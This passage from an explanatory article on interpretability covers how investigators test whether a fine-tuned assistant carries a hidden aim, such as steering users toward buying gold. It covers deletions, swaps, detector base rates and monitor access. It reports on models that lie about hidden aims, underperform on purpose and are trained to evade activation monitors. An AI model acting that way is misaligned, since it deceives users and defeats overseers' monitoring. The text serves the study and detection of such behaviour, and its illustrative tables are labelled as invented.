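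| Test | Original model | Original, after deletion | Trained model | Trained, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a fabricated software bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Playing a role with deceptive instructions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, the deletion had no effect on the original model, so the trained model had probably been relying on those concepts. In the second test, dishonesty rose by 0.18 in the trained model but also by 0.10 in the original, so perhaps only 0.08 of the rise came from removing what the training had added.

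The investigator also tries replacing "gold" with "timber". A swap that produces a specific, predicted change is stronger evidence than a deletion, because damage alone is unlikely to make a model recommend timber. However, a swap can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but some interventions activated them.

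On a pronoun task, two common measures of how far a hidden state is from normal did worse than chance at identifying such interventions, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46. A better check was to keep later neurons within the ranges they occupy when the model gives the same answer naturally, then measure how much of the intervention's effect remained. Its AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

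The problem may be rare in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. The share was about 30% for one grammar task on Qwen2.5-7B, but in that test they had barred the intervention from using the genuine direction.

Another safeguard is to vary the strength of the edit. The Claude researchers got 76 of 192 swaps to work at normal strength and 101 at double strength, so a weak edit can miss a real effect. But *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions often push hidden states outside their natural range, and stronger edits presumably make this worse.

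In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four models that judged statements true or false. They gradually moved the signal in one or two key neurons from its normal value to the opposite one. As they did, the contributions of 68 of the 81 later components they tested changed roughly linearly. An effect that grows steadily with the size of the edit is therefore more credible than one that appears only at an extreme setting.

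### When the summary stays the same

In the grower's case, deleting "gold" makes no measurable difference to the summary, so the content may be idle, as a leftover from fine-tuning would be. Researchers also found content with little visible effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they made the model begin its reply by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, the lens showed "BUT", yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases.

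A copy of the information may also remain elsewhere after the deletion, because a lens reads only a small part of each hidden state. Training a new probe for "gold" on the edited states would help show whether one does.

Other components can also compensate for a deletion. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this in several models after disabling attention heads, and describes it as imperfect and noisy. Ahmad and colleagues propose a simpler explanation. Of the components they tested, 52 worked against the main signal even in the undisturbed model, so weakening that signal also weakened the opposition to it. Under either explanation, deleting content can make it look less important than it is.

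A third possibility is that the model uses the content only later. The Claude researchers added a vector for "lightning" to a message that asked the model whether it had noticed an implanted thought. The model didn't write "lightning" until it named the thought in its reply. A test that stopped a few words earlier would have found no effect.

The investigator therefore continues the conversation by asking how the grower should invest a small surplus. The text of the summary is identical in every version, and the edit ends before the question arrives. Any effect of the edit must therefore come through the keys and values stored earlier. These are the invented results for 100 conversations of each kind:

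| Edit during the summary | Recommends gold | Recommends timber |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 1 |
| "Gold" deleted | 12 | 1 |
| "Gold" replaced with "timber" | 11 | 15 |
| Same-sized change to unrelated words | 30 | 1 |
| None, in the original model | 2 | 1 |

Content stored during the summary evidently contributes to the later advice, since deleting it reduced the number of times the model recommended gold. The model still recommended gold 12 times after the deletion, compared with 2 for the original model, which suggests that the fine-tuned model also arrives at gold afresh when it reads the question.

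### What each result supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability research often claims more than its evidence supports. A readout that predicts a behaviour shows that the information is decodable. An edit that changes the behaviour shows a causal effect under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found the mechanism. The table applies this reasoning to the grower's case.

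| Result | Strongest claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The words appear once and never again | There was one unexplained reading | Whether it was noise |
| They recur in new summaries | The concept is readable during this task | Where it comes from |
| They also appear in the original model | Fine-tuning did not introduce them | Whether the prompt or earlier training did |
| They vanish when one word of the prompt changes | That word brings up the concept | Whether the model uses it |
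| They survive changes to the prompt, but only in the fine-tuned model | Fine-tuning added content that the task does not call for | Whether the model uses it |
| Deleting the content changes nothing | Any effect on the outputs measured is too small for the test to detect | Whether the content is idle, duplicated or used later |
| Deletion and equal-sized controls both change the output | The output is sensitive to edits of this size | Whether this content matters |
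| Deletion changes the output and the controls do not | The content contributes to the output under these conditions | Whether it does so by the model's normal route |
| A swap produces the predicted change | The output depends on which concept is present | Whether it does so by the model's normal route |
| An edit during the summary changes a later answer | Stored content contributes to later behaviour | How far this extends to other conversations |

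The grower couldn't tell from any of these results whether the stored content caused a particular recommendation. To find out, the investigator would have to rerun that conversation with the same random choices, changing only the edit. The answer would apply only to that conversation.

### How many alarms are real

A company that ran a detector on every response would have far more than one case to judge. As an illustration, suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 responses are true cases, and that the detector catches 95% of them and falsely flags 1% of the rest:

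true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

share of alarms that are real = 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.9%

Catching more of the real cases would hardly help. Even a detector that caught all 100 would be right in only 1% of its alarms, because false alarms would far outnumber real cases.

A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged responses, would keep about 90 of the true cases and 100 of the false ones, so 47% of the remaining alarms would be real. A third test would leave about 86 true cases and one false one, but the three tests together would miss 14 true cases.

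This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the next more likely. Two readouts of the same hidden states are not independent. If the words "Golden Delicious" have put "gold" into a hidden state, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and a probe may all find it there. All three would be right about the hidden state but would mislead someone looking for a hidden aim. If a second readout confirmed every true alarm but also repeated 60% of the false ones, only 1.6% of the alarms raised by both would be real.

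A test that uses different evidence, such as asking for investment advice in new conversations, is closer to independent. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a system in which a probe checks everything and passes uncertain cases to a separate classifier. The system averages the two scores, assuming they provide complementary information. A developer could check that assumption by measuring how often the classifier also flags harmless responses that the probe wrongly flagged.

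That system forwards the cases whose scores are closest to the median. When only 100 responses in a million are true cases, nearly everything near the median is harmless, so it would make more sense to forward the cases with the highest scores.

Checking fewer responses can help as much as adding a test. If all 100 true cases occurred among 10,000 conversations about money, running the detector only on those conversations would raise 95 true alarms and 99 false ones. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating checks on important decisions for this reason. It also recommends reporting the share of alarms that are real for a range of base rates, because the true rate is seldom known precisely.

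### What a negative result rules out

How reassuring a negative result is depends on how often the method detects known cases. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is lying about a hidden aim, and a probe with a 2% false alarm rate then finds nothing. If the probe detects a fraction *d* of such lies, the remaining chance is

0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9 × 0.98]

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught 94% of the lies told by their model that promotes Bird Labs. At that rate, the chance falls from 10% to 0.7% if the probe finds nothing. The probe was much less accurate on their model that underperforms at maths. If a probe caught 5% of the lies, the chance would fall only to 9.7%, and the test would hardly be worth running. An investigator who doesn't know the model's aim can't be sure which rate applies.

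The detection rate also matters when a search through many responses finds nothing. If an investigator checks 1,000 random responses and confirms no true case, the true rate is probably below 3/(1,000 × *d*), with 95% confidence, where *d* is the fraction of true cases that the whole procedure detects. That limit is about 0.3% if *d* is 95%, and 6% if *d* is 5%.

Detection rates on known cases may also be too high, because known cases tend to be ones that people could find. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used hand-picked examples to estimate how often one of its monitors missed cheating, and still treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) showed that training can teach a model to evade activation monitors.

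### Text access and developer access

An outside tester who could only send prompts to the coin dealer's assistant would not have seen "gold" during the summary. But the tester could ask for investment advice in 100 conversations, ask the original model the same question if it is public, and find that the assistant recommends gold 31 times and the original model twice. This would show that the assistant favours gold, which is arguably what the grower most needs to know.

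Text access would not reveal idle content or show whether anything stored during the summary affected the advice. If the assistant denied having a hidden aim, the denial would be weak evidence, because an honest model would give the same answer.

The tester could run the conversation through a similar open model and read that model's hidden states instead, but this may lose information. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) found that monitors trained on the original run's hidden states did best on average for every model tested. Their advantage was often large on questions where the model's answer without a hint changed when the prompt was reworded.

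If the weights are downloadable, an outsider could do most of what the investigator did, but might not have the version from before the fine-tuning. A developer has both versions and the training data. If that data contained hundreds of conversations that end in a pitch for coins, the developer could explain the readings without editing hidden states. Access to a model's internals doesn't always help, though. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which it didn't improve the results of an AI agent that audits models.

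The access an examiner needs also depends on when they examine the model. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, distinguish between auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A monitor needs the hidden states while the model is running. An investigator can recompute them later, but only if the developer kept the exact version of the model and the full text of the conversation, including the system prompt.
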